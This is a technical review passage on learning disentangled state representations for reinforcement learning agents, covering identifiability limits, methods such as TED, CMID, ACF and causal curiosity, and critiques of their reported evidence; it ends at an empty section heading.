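*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* proves that no method can separate factors from images alone in every possible world. If two or more independent factors z have a probability density, there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, but every part of f(z) depends on every part of z.

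For Gaussian factors of equal spread, a rotation is such a function. For other distributions, f can be built in steps. Take a block whose position and size are independent and uniform between 0 and 1:

1. Convert each factor to a standard normal variable by matching percentiles. A position of 0.5 becomes 0, and a size of 0.9 becomes 1.28.
2. Rotate the pair by 45 degrees, which gives −0.91 and 0.91. The rotated variables are again independent standard normals.
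3. Convert each one back to the range from 0 to 1. The result is 0.18 and 0.82.

The new numbers are as independent and uniform as the old ones, but each depends on both factors. For example, if the size falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and the position stays at 0.5, the new pair changes from (0.18, 0.82) to (0.5, 0.5).

In one possible world, position and size are the true factors, and a camera turns them into images. In another, the true factors are the two remixed numbers, and the camera first undoes the remixing and then produces the image in the same way. Each image is as likely in one world as in the other, so a method that receives only images must learn the same code in both, however many images it receives. If that code separates position and size, it mixes the true factors of the second world.

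A person would find the second world contrived, but that judgement relies on knowledge that isn't in the images. A method therefore needs built-in assumptions that suit its data, and the β-VAE has one. In the example of position and brightness, it favoured the separate code because the two factors needed different precision. The theorem doesn't rule out success when the data happen to fit a method's assumptions.

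### How reliable the methods were in practice

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models using six methods, all variants of the VAE, with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds each. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in separation scores, and method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the random seed.

Settings that worked on one data set were little help on another. The researchers picked the setting with the best score on one data set, trained a model with it on another, and compared the result with a randomly chosen model. The picked setting did at least as well in only 59% of cases, compared with 81% when it was used on the same data set with a new seed. The researchers also could not reliably identify good models from reconstruction error or other quantities that need no labels.

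As the penalty grew, the parts of the noisy code generally became less correlated, as intended, but for most methods the means, which an agent would use as its code after training, became more correlated. A low training loss therefore did not guarantee that the parts of the final code were even uncorrelated.

These experiments used shuffled images of simple scenes. An agent has more information, because its observations arrive in order and its actions influence them. Locatello and colleagues named time, interaction and weak labels as promising sources of the missing information. More recently, Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues used the diversity of an agent's policies (*Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, 2025), and Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues used the effects of individual actions.

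### Using the order of observations

The order of observations in time can help separate factors because they change at different speeds. Suppose one factor has a correlation of 0.9 between one step and the next, and another has a correlation of 0.1. In a code rotated by 45 degrees, both parts have a correlation of 0.5. For Gaussian factors, the information that a part's present value gives about its next value is −½ ln(1 − ρ²), where ρ is this correlation. The total over both parts is 0.84 for a code that keeps the factors separate and 0.29 for the rotated one, so an objective that rewards the predictability of each part favours the separate code. If both factors had the same correlation, the totals would be equal, which is why LeJEPA can leave the rotation undetermined even though it trains on neighbouring video frames.

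Dunion, McInroe and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal Disentanglement of Representations for Improved Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into an additional training objective called TED. A classifier receives the codes of two observations and has to decide whether the second came directly after the first. Its score for a pair of codes z and z′ is

y = Σ_i [ |k_i z_i + k′_i z′_i + b_i| − (m_i z_i + n_i)² ] + c,

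where all letters other than z and z′ are learned constants. The score compares each part of the code only with the same part one observation later, then adds the results. The classifier can't combine different parts to undo a mixture, so the encoder has to do the separating.

Some false pairs join observations from different episodes, which the classifier can detect from factors that stay fixed within an episode, such as the background colour. The rest join distant observations from the same episode, where only the state factors differ. The encoder trains on this objective and the agent's reward at the same time.

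Dunion and colleagues trained simulated robots with a narrow range of colours and then switched to unseen colours. Agents with TED lost less performance than the same agents without it, or recovered faster. TED also helped agents on new levels of two video games. The researchers used the Z-diff test to measure how well the codes separated the factors in the robot tasks. The table shows the test classifier's accuracy for one base algorithm, RAD, which trains on randomly altered images. CURL trains the encoder to give similar codes to altered copies of the same image and has no term for separating factors.

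| Method | Swinging up a pole | Spinning an object | Reaching with an arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| RAD with TED | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| CURL | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

TED raised the score of its base algorithm in every task, but CURL scored higher in the spinning task. With another base algorithm, SVEA, the pole task score was 0.64 with TED, against 0.92 for CURL. This kind of score also doesn't measure whether each factor has a single part. When an ordinary linear classifier replaced TED's part-by-part score, the agent still coped better with new colours than plain RAD, though less well than with full TED, so some of the benefit came from learning about time in general.

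No theorem guarantees that TED will find the factors. Earlier theorems cover data in which the statistics of all factors stay constant over time, or data in which they change. An agent's observations contain both kinds of factor, because colours are redrawn at random while the agent's movements change as it learns. The theorems also assume that the factors are independent, which an agent's behaviour often makes untrue.

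### Factors that occur together in training

If large blocks are usually red, no code can have one part for size and another for colour and also keep the two parts independent. An objective that demands independence then pushes the encoder to put both factors into the same part. In a second study, Dunion, McInroe and colleagues (2023), in *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced independence with a weaker condition:

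I(z_n ; other parts | previous value of z_n, previous action) = 0.

Given a part's previous value and the last action, the other parts provide no further information about that part's present value. A code that keeps the factors separate can meet this condition even when the factors are correlated. For example, size may predict colour, but it doesn't improve the prediction if the colour one step earlier is known.

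The method, CMID, trains the encoder against a second network:

1. Take a real code and choose one part, for instance the third.
2. Find five other moments at which the third part had a similar previous value and the agent had taken a similar action.
3. Make a fake code by keeping the third part and swapping in the other parts from one of these moments.
4. Train the second network to tell real codes from fake ones, and train the encoder to make this impossible.

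If the other parts carry no extra information about the third, the swap makes no detectable difference. In theory, the condition needs the full history of the part and the actions, but Dunion and colleagues used only the last step because longer histories slowed learning.

The CMID experiments used simulated robots that came in two versions, with different limb lengths or joint positions. Each version needed different behaviour. In training, version A was blue and version B green in 95% of episodes. The test reversed the colours. The table gives the average return over five seeds immediately after the reversal, with SVEA as the base algorithm.

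| Task | SVEA | SVEA with TED | SVEA with CMID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole | 233 | 577 | 746 |
| Walking | 461 | 543 | 794 |
| Spinning an object | 634 | 755 | 940 |
| Standing on one leg | 686 | 624 | 826 |

CMID raised the return by 77% on average, including a second test in which colour and version were unrelated. The gain in the standing task is uncertain because the plain algorithm's result there had a standard error of 171. In the pole task, the agent also did better with 216 other colours, averaging a return of 692 against 220. A variant that required ordinary independence did worse than CMID. The benefit shrank when the training correlation reached 0.99, and training with CMID took 67% longer on average.

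The evidence that CMID separates the factors is weaker than the evidence that it helps the agent. Dunion and colleagues give no separation score because, they argue, existing scores assume independent factors. Instead they show saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influence each part of the code. Some parts of the CMID code responded mainly to the length of the pole, while parts of the plain code responded to many things at once. But the researchers could have drawn colours and versions independently for a set of test images, as they had drawn the factors for TED, and computed a score on those images.

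The condition is also too weak to guarantee separation. Pole length and colour both stay fixed during an episode, so in a noise-free code, a part that depends only on these two has the same value at every step. Its previous value predicts it perfectly, so the condition holds however the part mixes length and colour. The condition can rule out mixtures of a fixed factor with a moving one, such as colour with the pole's angle, but it can't by itself explain a clean split between length and colour.

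### Two objectives from Brown University

In the Brown University master's thesis *Learning Disentangled Representations for Deep Reinforcement Learning using Self-Supervised Learning*, Raman (2025) proposes two further objectives that need no factor labels. The first, CovIK, pushes the covariance matrix of the code towards the identity matrix so that the parts become uncorrelated. To keep the code informative, it also trains another network to infer the agent's action from two successive codes. A penalty discourages many parts from changing at once.

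The second objective, MaskedFD, predicts the next code from the current code and the action. A learned table of weights, the mask, determines how much each part of the current code contributes to predicting each part of the next code. Training pushes the mask towards the identity matrix, so that each part depends mainly on its own previous value. A second network compares the predictions with real and shuffled next codes.

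The covariance term of CovIK can't separate factors by itself. If independent factors have equal variance, a code that mixes them by rotation has the same identity covariance matrix as one that separates them. MaskedFD has more information to use, because mixing two factors with different dynamics usually makes the future of each part of the code depend on both parts. But some factors truly depend on others, such as a door that opens only when the agent holds a key. Pressure towards the identity matrix works against recording that dependence.

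Raman chose three grid games for the tests, the largest with about a billion states. According to the abstract, the codes show strong separation and policies generalise better, but the thesis contains no measurements, and its introduction has a placeholder where the summary of results should be. The thesis therefore provides no evidence yet that its two ideas work. Both objectives also use the agent's actions, so neither relies on watching alone.

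### What a few weak labels add

*Weakly-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Controllable Behavior* (2020) shows that a little human help can make a big difference. Its method, weakly-supervised control, uses answers to questions about pairs of images, such as which image shows the door open wider, so nobody has to measure the door's angle. These answers supply the information that the impossibility theorem shows is missing. In a remixed world, the door's angle would not be one of the factors, and questions about the true factors would have different answers.

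In the first stage, a generator learns to produce image pairs that a discriminator can't distinguish from the labelled pairs, and an encoder learns to recover each generated image's code. In the second stage, the agent sets itself goals in the parts of the code that a person has marked as relevant, such as the position of one block. Its reward rises as it gets closer to the goal, as measured in those parts.

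The researchers tested the latent code on a simulated robot arm that pushes blocks. They measured the correlation between each true factor and the part of the code assigned to it. For a plain VAE, they used whichever part correlated best with each factor.

| Factor | Plain VAE | With weak labels |
|---|---|---|
| Block position, one block (x, y) | 0.78, 0.65 | 0.97, 0.95 |
| Block position, three blocks (x, y) | 0.12, 0.15 | 0.96, 0.92 |

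In a scene with three blocks and changing light, 1,024 labelled pairs were enough for a correlation of at least 0.80 on all nine factors. With 128 pairs, the lowest correlation was 0.32. Correlations fell as more labels were wrong, from around 0.8 with 5% wrong to between 0.6 and 0.7 with 10% wrong. On photographs of a real robot with five blocks, correlations ranged from about 0.5 to 0.75.

The agents also learned faster than agents that set goals in a VAE code, especially in complicated scenes. Labels for only the relevant factors were enough. A VAE that had to predict the exact factor values as a side task did worse, even though its labels were more detailed. This suggests that how the method used the labels mattered, as well as the information in them.

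The comparison was somewhat unfair to the VAE, because both encoders trained on only 256 or 512 images. Unlabelled images are easy to collect, so a VAE would normally have many more. The correlations also don't show whether a part of the code encodes factors other than its own.

People can answer such questions only about what the images show, not about hidden properties such as mass. The unlabelled methods have a similar limit. DARLA and CMID encode one image at a time, and TED encodes a short stack of frames. Their tests varied visible factors such as colour, position and limb length, but did not check whether a code can separate mass from friction.

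## Can an agent find the factors by changing them one at a time?

An agent can change one thing and check what else changes. If one action moves a block and another opens a door, each action should change only one part of a code that represents the block and the door separately. Several training objectives reward this pattern for state factors that the agent's actions alter. However, Muñoz-Gil, Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* that in many physical experiments, actions reveal a system's properties without changing them.

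### A policy for each part of the code

Bengio, Thomas and colleagues (2017), in *Independently Controllable Features*, paired every part of the code with its own policy, a rule for choosing actions. Each policy should change its own part and leave the others alone. Their measure of success is selectivity:

sel(s, a, k) = E[ |f_k(s′) − f_k(s)| / Σ_i |f_i(s′) − f_i(s)| ].

Here s and s′ are the observations before and after action a, f_k is part k of the code, and E is the average over possible outcomes. Selectivity is 1 if only part k changes and 0 if part k stays the same.

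Suppose a square on a grid moves one step to the right. In the code (x, y), only the first number changes, so its selectivity is 1. In a code rotated by 45 degrees, both numbers change equally, and each has a selectivity of 0.5. Selectivity is therefore higher for (x, y), although both codes have the same reconstruction error.

This preference depends on the available actions. If the agent could move only diagonally, the rotated code would have perfect selectivity and (x, y) would not. With this objective, the agent learns whatever quantities its actions change separately, even if a person would have chosen others.

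Bengio and colleagues train the encoder f, the decoder g and the policies π_k together to minimise

½‖s − g(f(s))‖² − λ Σ_k Σ_a π_k(a | s) · log sel(s, a, k),

where λ sets the weight of selectivity against reconstruction. The agent needs no other reward.

In their first test, four actions moved a small square up, down, left or right. Two of the code's four parts recovered the square's vertical position, and the other two its horizontal position. The researchers rewarded each policy only for increasing its part, so moving up and moving down each got a separate part. No part mixed the coordinates, but the code still falls short of the strict definition because each coordinate takes up two parts. An ordinary autoencoder rebuilt the images properly but did not separate the coordinates.

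A follow-up, *Independently Controllable Factors* (2017), showed that the method still worked on this grid when the agent spent up to half the time doing nothing or moving at random. Another test used two handwritten digits, each with its own four actions. Even without the reconstruction term, each of the four coordinates had an almost linear relationship with at least one part of the code. The evidence in both papers consists of plots, with no separation scores.

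Giving each factor its own part of the code makes sense only if every scene contains the same objects. If the number of objects varies, part 3 of the code, for example, can't always represent the position of the red circle. The code also has to distinguish a scene with a red circle and a blue square from one with a red square and a blue circle. Neuroscientists call this the binding problem.

Thomas and colleagues therefore replaced the index k with a vector φ in *Disentangling the independently controllable factors of variation by interacting with the world*. A network generates φ from the current code h and some random noise. The vector describes a change in the code, and a policy then tries to bring that change about. Its reward is

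S(h, φ) = E[ log ( A(h′, h, φ) / E_φ′[A(h′, h, φ′)] ) ],

where h′ is the code afterwards, A is high when the actual change h′ − h resembles φ, and the denominator averages over other changes the network could have proposed. The researchers prove that the expected reward is a lower bound on the mutual information between φ and h′, given h.

They tested this version in MazeBase, a set of simple two-dimensional games, with a code of two numbers. The learned changes formed four clusters, one for each direction of movement. A duplicate "up" action joined the existing "up" cluster, and a combined "down and left" action formed no significant cluster of its own. The directions for x and y were orthogonal in the code.

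But orthogonal directions need not line up with the parts of the code. In this experiment, A depended only on the distance between h′ − h and φ, so rotating the codes and φ together would not change the reward. The researchers also note that their output layer places the changes on the corners of a hypercube. With two numbers, the corners include (1, 1) and (1, −1), so a single step would change both numbers. The general version therefore lost the original ratio's preference for separate parts.

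Training was also unstable. The network that generates φ often collapsed to generating only a few of the possible changes, and policies tended to settle on a single action too early. Some longer action sequences did succeed. One policy walked the agent two cells down and then toggled a switch, and it brought the agent back after a random action moved it away. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues judge that this line of work had limited success in aligning even the code of a two-dimensional grid with the true coordinates.

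### A lamp with two switches

Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues developed Action-Controllable Factorization (ACF), which uses recorded transitions to compare what follows an action with what follows when the agent does nothing. ACF does not learn a policy for each factor. The researchers released it in October 2025 and published a revised version with further tests in August 2026.

One example is a desk lamp with one switch for power and another that changes the light between warm and cold. Suppose the lamp is off and set to warm, and each property has a 10% chance of changing by itself when nobody touches the switches. Flipping the power switch raises the chance of the lamp turning on from 10% to 90% and has no effect on the colour.

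| Next state | Probability after flipping the power switch | Probability after doing nothing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| On, warm | 0.81 | 0.09 | 9 |
| On, cold | 0.09 | 0.01 | 9 |
| Off, warm | 0.09 | 0.81 | 1/9 |
| Off, cold | 0.01 | 0.09 | 1/9 |

The probabilities depend on both properties, but the ratio depends only on whether the lamp is on, because the chance of each colour is the same in both columns and cancels out.

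The same happens with images. Let s and s′ be the true states behind the images x and x′, and let a₀ be the action of doing nothing. If each image determines the state, then T(x′ | x, a) = V(x′) · T(s′ | s, a). The term V(x′) accounts for how the camera stretches or compresses the space of states, and it doesn't depend on the action. If action a affects only factor j, then

log [ T(x′ | x, a) / T(x′ | x, a₀) ]
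= log [ V(x′) Π_i T(s′_i | s, a) / ( V(x′) Π_i T(s′_i | s, a₀) ) ]
= log [ T(s′_j | s, a) / T(s′_j | s, a₀) ].

V(x′) cancels, and so does every factor that changes as it would have if the agent had done nothing. This assumes that the factors change independently of one another, given the current state and the action. They may still influence each other over time, because each probability depends on the whole current state s. If an action affects two factors, the ratio depends on both.

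### Learning the ratio from images

ACF must estimate the ratio without the true states. Its encoder turns each image into a code z, and a small network for each part i computes an energy E_i(z′_i, a, z), which is high if z′_i is a likely next value of that part after action a. The model's probability for the whole next code is proportional to exp(Σ_i E_i(z′_i, a, z)). Each energy depends on the whole current code but only one part of the next code.

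The encoder and the energies train together on these losses:

- The forward loss requires the energies to pick out the true next code from a batch of 128, given the current code and the action.
- The inverse loss requires them to identify the action from the codes before and after it.
- The ratio loss trains a yes-or-no classifier for every action except doing nothing. The classifier decides whether a transition followed that action, and transitions from other actions serve as counterexamples. Its log-odds are Σ_i [E_i(z′_i, a, z) − E_i(z′_i, a₀, z)], which is the model's estimate of the log ratio.
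- The policy loss estimates how often the agent chose each action in each state. The ratio loss uses this to correct for actions that are common in the data.

ACF has no decoder, so it never reconstructs an image. The forward and inverse losses ensure that the code keeps the information needed to predict the effects of actions, but they don't determine how that information is arranged, since rotating the code leaves probability densities unchanged. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues conjecture that the ratio loss determines the arrangement. Each classifier has to distinguish its own action from all the others, which should push it to rely on a part of the code that the other classifiers don't use.

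### What the theorem requires

Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues prove that each part of the code is an invertible, smooth function of exactly one factor under the following conditions:

- The possible states form a single connected, continuous region. The camera maps states to images smoothly and reversibly, and so does the encoder from images to codes.
- Every factor responds to some action in a way that differs clearly from its natural course. The proof also uses a state in which the available actions reach every factor, with one factor per action.
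- The energies match the true log-probabilities of each part's next value, up to a constant.
- The solution is sparse. Replacing "do nothing" with any other action changes the slope of the energy for at most one part of the code.

The proof compares slopes. The log ratio for the power switch changes only with the lamp's power, so its slope is zero in every other factor. Sparsity means the learned log ratio has a non-zero slope in only one part of the code. The chain rule then implies that this part depends only on power. Repeating the argument for the other actions matches each factor to a part. The match is the same in every region because the states are connected and the functions are smooth.

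Sparsity is the condition that rules out rotated codes, and the losses don't always enforce it. Suppose an agent moves on a plane, each coordinate receives Gaussian noise of equal variance at every step, and the action "right" adds 1 to x. The log ratio for "right" is then

(2(x′ − x) − 1) / (2σ²),

which is a straight line in x′. In a code rotated by 45 degrees, x′ is (c₁′ + c₂′)/√2, so the same line is the sum of one term in c₁′ and another in c₂′. The energies can represent this sum exactly. The rotated noise is also independent in each part, so every loss reaches the same minimum as with the code (x, y). The rotated solution isn't sparse, but nothing in the losses penalises it.

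Details of the training may still favour the separate code. ACF adds noise to the codes and keeps each part between −1 and 1. A square world fills this range best when its axes line up with the parts, which makes the noise matter less. If the log ratio is curved, the requirement that the energies add up also works against rotated codes, even without the ratio loss, because a function of c₁′ + c₂′ can be split into a term for each part only if it is linear.

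Most of the test environments don't meet the theorem's conditions. Grid2D has continuous positions, but Taxi, FourRooms and DoorKey are grid games with separate cells. In DoorKey, the agent must hold the key before it can open the door, so there is no state in which it can do both actions, picking up the key and opening the door. The experiments therefore test whether the method works when the theorem's conditions don't hold.

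### Results on four grid worlds

In all four environments, the encoder received colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. Each data set had 150,000 transitions, which the researchers collected so as to cover the states and actions well. They tried 50 random settings for each method and trained with five seeds. They compared ACF with three other methods:

- Generalized contrastive learning (GCL) trains a classifier on real and mismatched data, and under suitable assumptions this separates factors.
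- Disentanglement via mechanism sparsity (DMS) is a VAE that favours few links from actions to parts of the code and few links between parts.
- Markov state abstractions (here "Markov") learns from forward and inverse predictions and has no term for separating factors.

The table gives the August 2026 results as the mean diagonal of the R² matrix, followed by the largest off-diagonal value. A perfect code would score 1 and 0.

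| Method | Grid2D | FourRooms | Taxi | DoorKey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACF | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.79, 0.01 | 0.64, 0.35 | 0.49, 0.71 |
| GCL | 0.98, 0.00 | 0.15, 0.08 | 0.53, 0.53 | 0.40, 0.46 |
| DMS | 0.63, 0.07 | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.22, 0.22 | 0.22, 0.52 |
| Markov | 0.52, 0.87 | 0.08, 0.06 | 0.28, 0.31 | 0.13, 0.31 |

ACF has the highest diagonal in every environment. Its lead is clearest in FourRooms, where the agent can turn, so whether "forward" changes x or y depends on the direction it faces. DMS assumes a single fixed set of links and had difficulty converging in FourRooms. GCL does almost as well as ACF on Grid2D, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap on Taxi and DoorKey.

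On DoorKey, ACF also has the largest off-diagonal value of the four methods, so at least one factor is easy to predict from a part of its code that should represent something else. This doesn't make ACF the worst method, since a code can have low off-diagonal values just because it contains little information, as with DMS on FourRooms.

The off-diagonal value of 0.25 for DoorKey in the 2025 version is an average over rows, whereas the 2026 table appears to give the largest stray entry in the whole matrix. The 2026 table also corrects for correlations between the factors. If the other true factors predict factor j with an R² of b_j, the corrected score is

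max(R² − b_j, 0) / (1 − b_j).

This correction can't raise a score when b_j is non-negative. But ACF's diagonal on FourRooms is 0.72 in the uncorrected table and 0.79 in the corrected one, which suggests that the tables come from different runs.

The researchers also used a test that depends less on such correlations. They trained a network to predict all factors from the whole code, replaced one part of the code with its average, and measured how much worse the predictions became. This gives two scores, which correspond to disentanglement and completeness in DCI. ACF scored 1.00 on both for Grid2D. On DoorKey it scored 0.47 and 0.48, well above GCL's 0.27 and 0.29 but far from full separation.

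### Which part of the method does the separating?

Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues removed the losses one at a time on DoorKey to find out which ones matter. "Factored Markov" combines ACF's energies with the Markov method's losses. The off-diagonal values are row averages, as in the 2025 version.

| Version | Mean diagonal | Off-diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| Full ACF | 0.565 ± 0.042 | 0.250 ± 0.021 |
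| Without the inverse loss | 0.529 ± 0.027 | 0.192 ± 0.028 |
| Without the ratio loss | 0.508 ± 0.077 | 0.235 ± 0.035 |
| Factored Markov | 0.486 ± 0.049 | 0.264 ± 0.034 |
| Without the policy loss | 0.463 ± 0.069 | 0.230 ± 0.054 |
| Without the forward loss | 0.199 ± 0.059 | 0.103 ± 0.034 |

The researchers conclude that every loss is important, but the table supports this for only some of them. Removing the forward loss clearly ruins the code. Removing the ratio loss lowers the diagonal by 0.057, which is less than the spread of 0.077 among the runs without it, and removing the inverse loss lowers the diagonal by only 0.036. The off-diagonal values improve slightly when either loss is removed.

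The 2025 version labels the spreads as standard deviations, while the 2026 version labels the same numbers as 95% confidence intervals. Under either label, chance could explain the drops for both the ratio and inverse losses. If the spreads are standard deviations over five seeds, each drop is only about one and a half times its standard error.

This is a significant gap in the evidence, because the ratio loss is the part of ACF that is supposed to separate the factors. The form of the energies seems to matter more. The original Markov method has an uncorrected diagonal of only 0.16 on DoorKey, compared with 0.486 for Factored Markov. Moves on a grid lead to definite cells, so their log ratios are far from linear, and energies that add up across parts could disfavour mixed codes even without the ratio loss. An ablation on FourRooms, where ACF had its clearest lead, would show whether the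 ratio loss helps more there.

### Factors that the method misses

The abstract states that ACF recovers the true controllable factors from pixels. This fits the Grid2D results but overstates those on DoorKey. Part of the shortfall comes from ACF's design, which cannot isolate the door's position because no action moves the door. In the 2025 results, the code did not identify the door's vertical coordinate, which the agent needs to reach the door. DMS partly recovered factors that no action changes, because it also uses the links between factors.

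Uncontrollable factors probably don't explain the whole gap. DoorKey's seven-part code suggests that it has seven factors. If it does, and both coordinates of the door scored 0, the other five factors would have averaged 0.79 to give the overall mean of 0.565.

In Taxi, driving with the passenger on board changes two factors at once, so the ratio depends on both. The agent can still move the empty taxi, which provides some evidence that the taxi's position is separate from the passenger's. ACF's diagonal in Taxi is 0.64, the highest of the four methods but still well below 1.

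ACF also needs an action that does nothing, and the effects of other actions must show at the next step. If a button opens a door ten steps later, comparing successive images won't connect the button press to the door. The experiments used only discrete actions, and the researchers left continuous control for later work because effects there are often delayed. ACF also assumes that each image determines the state, which fails when one object disappears behind another.

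The researchers also tested whether the code helps with planning in Taxi. They froze the encoders, trained models to predict the next code and the reward, and planned with two standard methods. The hand-designed code earned the highest return, and ACF came second. A model that learns which factors depend on which worked much better with ACF's code than with the other methods' codes, but ACF came third in prediction error. The researchers did not compare ACF's code with a rotated copy of it, so the better planning may be due to the information in the code as well as its arrangement.

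### Later work in 2026

Some later studies address problems that ACF leaves open. *Block Disentanglement in CRL* (October 2026) makes sparsity an explicit training objective. On a benchmark that matches its assumptions, it trains for sparse scores (the slopes of log-probabilities), which encourages the separation of single factors. In more realistic tests with visual observations, it uses a weaker objective that separates only blocks of variables.

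*IADD-TR* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) also uses the action of doing nothing. It splits each step into the immediate effect of the action and the natural change that follows. Many splits would predict the data equally well, so it requires that a zero action have no immediate effect on the observable state. Without this requirement, a model trained on a car that accelerates near the start of its route and brakes near the end may wrongly learn that braking carries the car further. But the agents receive state vectors instead of images, so the method doesn't have to discover the observable factors.

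Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervene, Calibrate, Discover*, work from images and set one variable at a time, such as the tilt of a domino. However, they train their encoder with labels that give the value and identity of every factor. The labels separate the factors, and the interventions are then used to find out which factors cause which. In a controlled test with dominoes, 1,800 intervention records were enough to recover the true causal graph, while the same number of extra passive observations left the direction of six links undecided.

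The number of factors is another open problem, since ACF's code has a fixed length. *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (2026) models an environment whose state can gain variables when the agent moves to a new task.

*On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) examines theoretically when a world model determines both the state and the average effect of each action. Klindt and colleagues suggest treating actions as interventions to extend their result on LeJEPA, which so far covers only states. In their experiments with a simulated arm, the code matched the true state up to a linear transformation when the data covered the arm's positions evenly, but not when a goal-directed policy kept the arm in a small range of positions. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting data with broad coverage,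 which an agent pursuing a task wouldn't necessarily collect.

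## How does an agent build a hierarchical binary code by experimenting?

No action changes a block's mass, so methods that look for the factors an action changes will miss it. Sontakke and colleagues designed causal curiosity for such hidden properties. Their agent searches for a short experiment that sorts blocks into two groups, which gives each block one bit of its code. It then repeats the search inside each group. A three-bit code could record whether a block is heavy, whether it is large and whether it is round.

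### Actions that open and close causal links

A push can't show whether a block is heavy or the floor is rough, but a lift can. To describe this, Sontakke and colleagues split the state into a controllable part s^c, such as the block's position, and the set H of hidden properties. At each step only some members of H affect what happens. A selector function f_sel picks them out, and the next controllable state follows the distribution

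φ(s^c_{t+1} | s^c_t, f_sel(H, s^c_t, a_t), a_t).

For a push along the floor, f_sel returns both mass and friction. Once the block is in the air, f_sel no longer returns friction. One can picture a causal graph with an arrow from every hidden property to the outcome, where the agent's actions open or close a gate on each arrow. The agent never computes f_sel, which only describes the physics. The ideal experiment is a sequence of actions for which f_sel returns the same single property at every step.

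Even lifting a block meets this ideal only if other factors, such as gravity, stay fixed. The hand works against the block's weight, which is mass times gravity, so a heavy block under weak gravity can behave like a light one under strong gravity.

For each causal factor, their definition requires a sequence of actions that sorts the observed trajectories into separate clusters. For any two clusters C_a and C_b,

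min { d(o, o′) : o in C_a, o′ in C_b } > ε,

where d is a distance between trajectories and ε is the smallest gap that counts. Sontakke and colleagues always use two clusters.

The gap has to appear in the outcomes, even if the factor itself has none. For example, masses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 kg are evenly spaced, but a lift of fixed strength raises the lighter blocks and leaves the heavier ones on the floor. The resulting bit records whether a block's mass is above or below a threshold, which depends on how hard the hand lifts. The definition also requires a unique sequence of actions for each factor, but agents with different random seeds found different ways to test mass.

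### Why a short description should mean few causes

The agent doesn't know which factors exist, so it can't aim an experiment at one of them. Sontakke and colleagues therefore look for experiments whose outcomes are easy to describe. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The mechanisms are independent, meaning that how friction acts reveals nothing about how mass acts.
2. The information that each cause puts into the trajectories therefore adds up, because independent contributions don't cancel out.
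3. Trajectories with fewer causes need shorter descriptions.
4. An agent that looks for the shortest description will find actions that few causes affect.

The length of a description is L(M) + L(O | M), where L(M) is the length of a model M and L(O | M) is the length of the trajectories O once the model is known. Sontakke and colleagues fix M as a model with two clusters, so L(M) is constant and the agent only has to reduce L(O | M). Each block's trajectory is then described by its cluster and its deviation from that cluster's typical trajectory. These deviations are small if mass alone decides whether a block leaves the floor, but if friction matters too, the trajectories may form four groups, which two clusters describe badly.

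If the hand never touches the blocks, all trajectories are the same and the description is as short as it can be, so the argument, taken literally, favors doing nothing. But such an experiment reveals no causes, when it should isolate one. A short description also doesn't guarantee a single cause, since two causes acting together can still produce two tidy groups. The reward that the researchers actually compute deals with the first problem, because it also requires the groups to be far apart.

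### The reward, worked out for four blocks

Let C₁ and C₂ be the two groups of trajectories. The reward for a sequence of actions is

(smallest distance between C₁ and C₂) − (largest distance within C₁) − (largest distance within C₂).

The distance is soft dynamic time warping. Ordinary dynamic time warping matches the points of two trajectories in order, and may match one point to several neighbours, as if stretching time. It adds up the differences between matched points and keeps the matching with the smallest total. The soft version replaces this minimum with a smooth approximation. The example below uses the ordinary version and invented measurements at four moments.

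| Block | Mass | Underside | Height during a lift (cm) | Distance moved in a push (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 kg | smooth | 0, 4, 8, 8 | 0, 0, 0, 8 |
| B | 0.2 kg | rough | 0, 0, 4, 8 | 0, 0, 0, 5 |
| C | 0.4 kg | smooth | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 4 |
| D | 0.5 kg | rough | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |

In the lift, block B makes the same movement as block A one moment later. Their heights differ by a total of 8 cm when compared moment by moment, but time warping removes the delay, so their distance is 0. The distance between C and D is 1. The closest pair from different groups is B and C. Time warping matches B's heights of 4 and 8 with C's final height of 1, so their distance is 3 + 7 = 10. The reward for the lift is the distance between the groups minus the distances within them, 10 − 0 − 1 = 9.

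In the push, the distance between two blocks is the difference between their last numbers. Grouping the blocks by mass gives 1 − 3 − 3 = −5. The best grouping separates block A from the rest and scores 3 − 0 − 4 = −1. Leaving the blocks alone makes every distance 0 and scores 0, which is better than the ambiguous push but worse than the lift. The agent will therefore prefer the lift, although nobody told it about mass.

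Sontakke and colleagues describe the reward as a modified silhouette score. The silhouette score averages over all outcomes, but this reward depends on the extremes, so one stray block can lower the reward for an experiment that otherwise separates the blocks well. A group with a single member has no internal distance, so the formula doesn't penalize an experiment for isolating one odd block.

### The search for an experiment

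The agent finds its experiments with the cross-entropy method, a search that repeatedly samples plans and moves towards the best ones:

1. Draw 30 plans at random. Each plan is a sequence of 6 control signals for the robot's joints, and at first every permitted signal is equally likely.
2. Carry out each plan on every block in the training set, resetting the scene each time.
3. Group the resulting trajectories into two clusters and compute the reward for each plan.
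4. Keep the best 10%, which is 3 plans, and adjust the sampling distribution to make similar plans more likely.
5. Repeat until there have been 10 rounds.

The search tries 300 plans on each of 60 blocks, which makes 18,000 runs for the first experiment. The agent tests its plans in the simulator itself, so it doesn't need a world model to predict their outcomes. It also fixes all six signals in advance. As Arana-Catania and Guo note, the plan can't respond to what happens during the experiment, for example by tightening the grip when a block starts to slip.

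### From one bit to a tree

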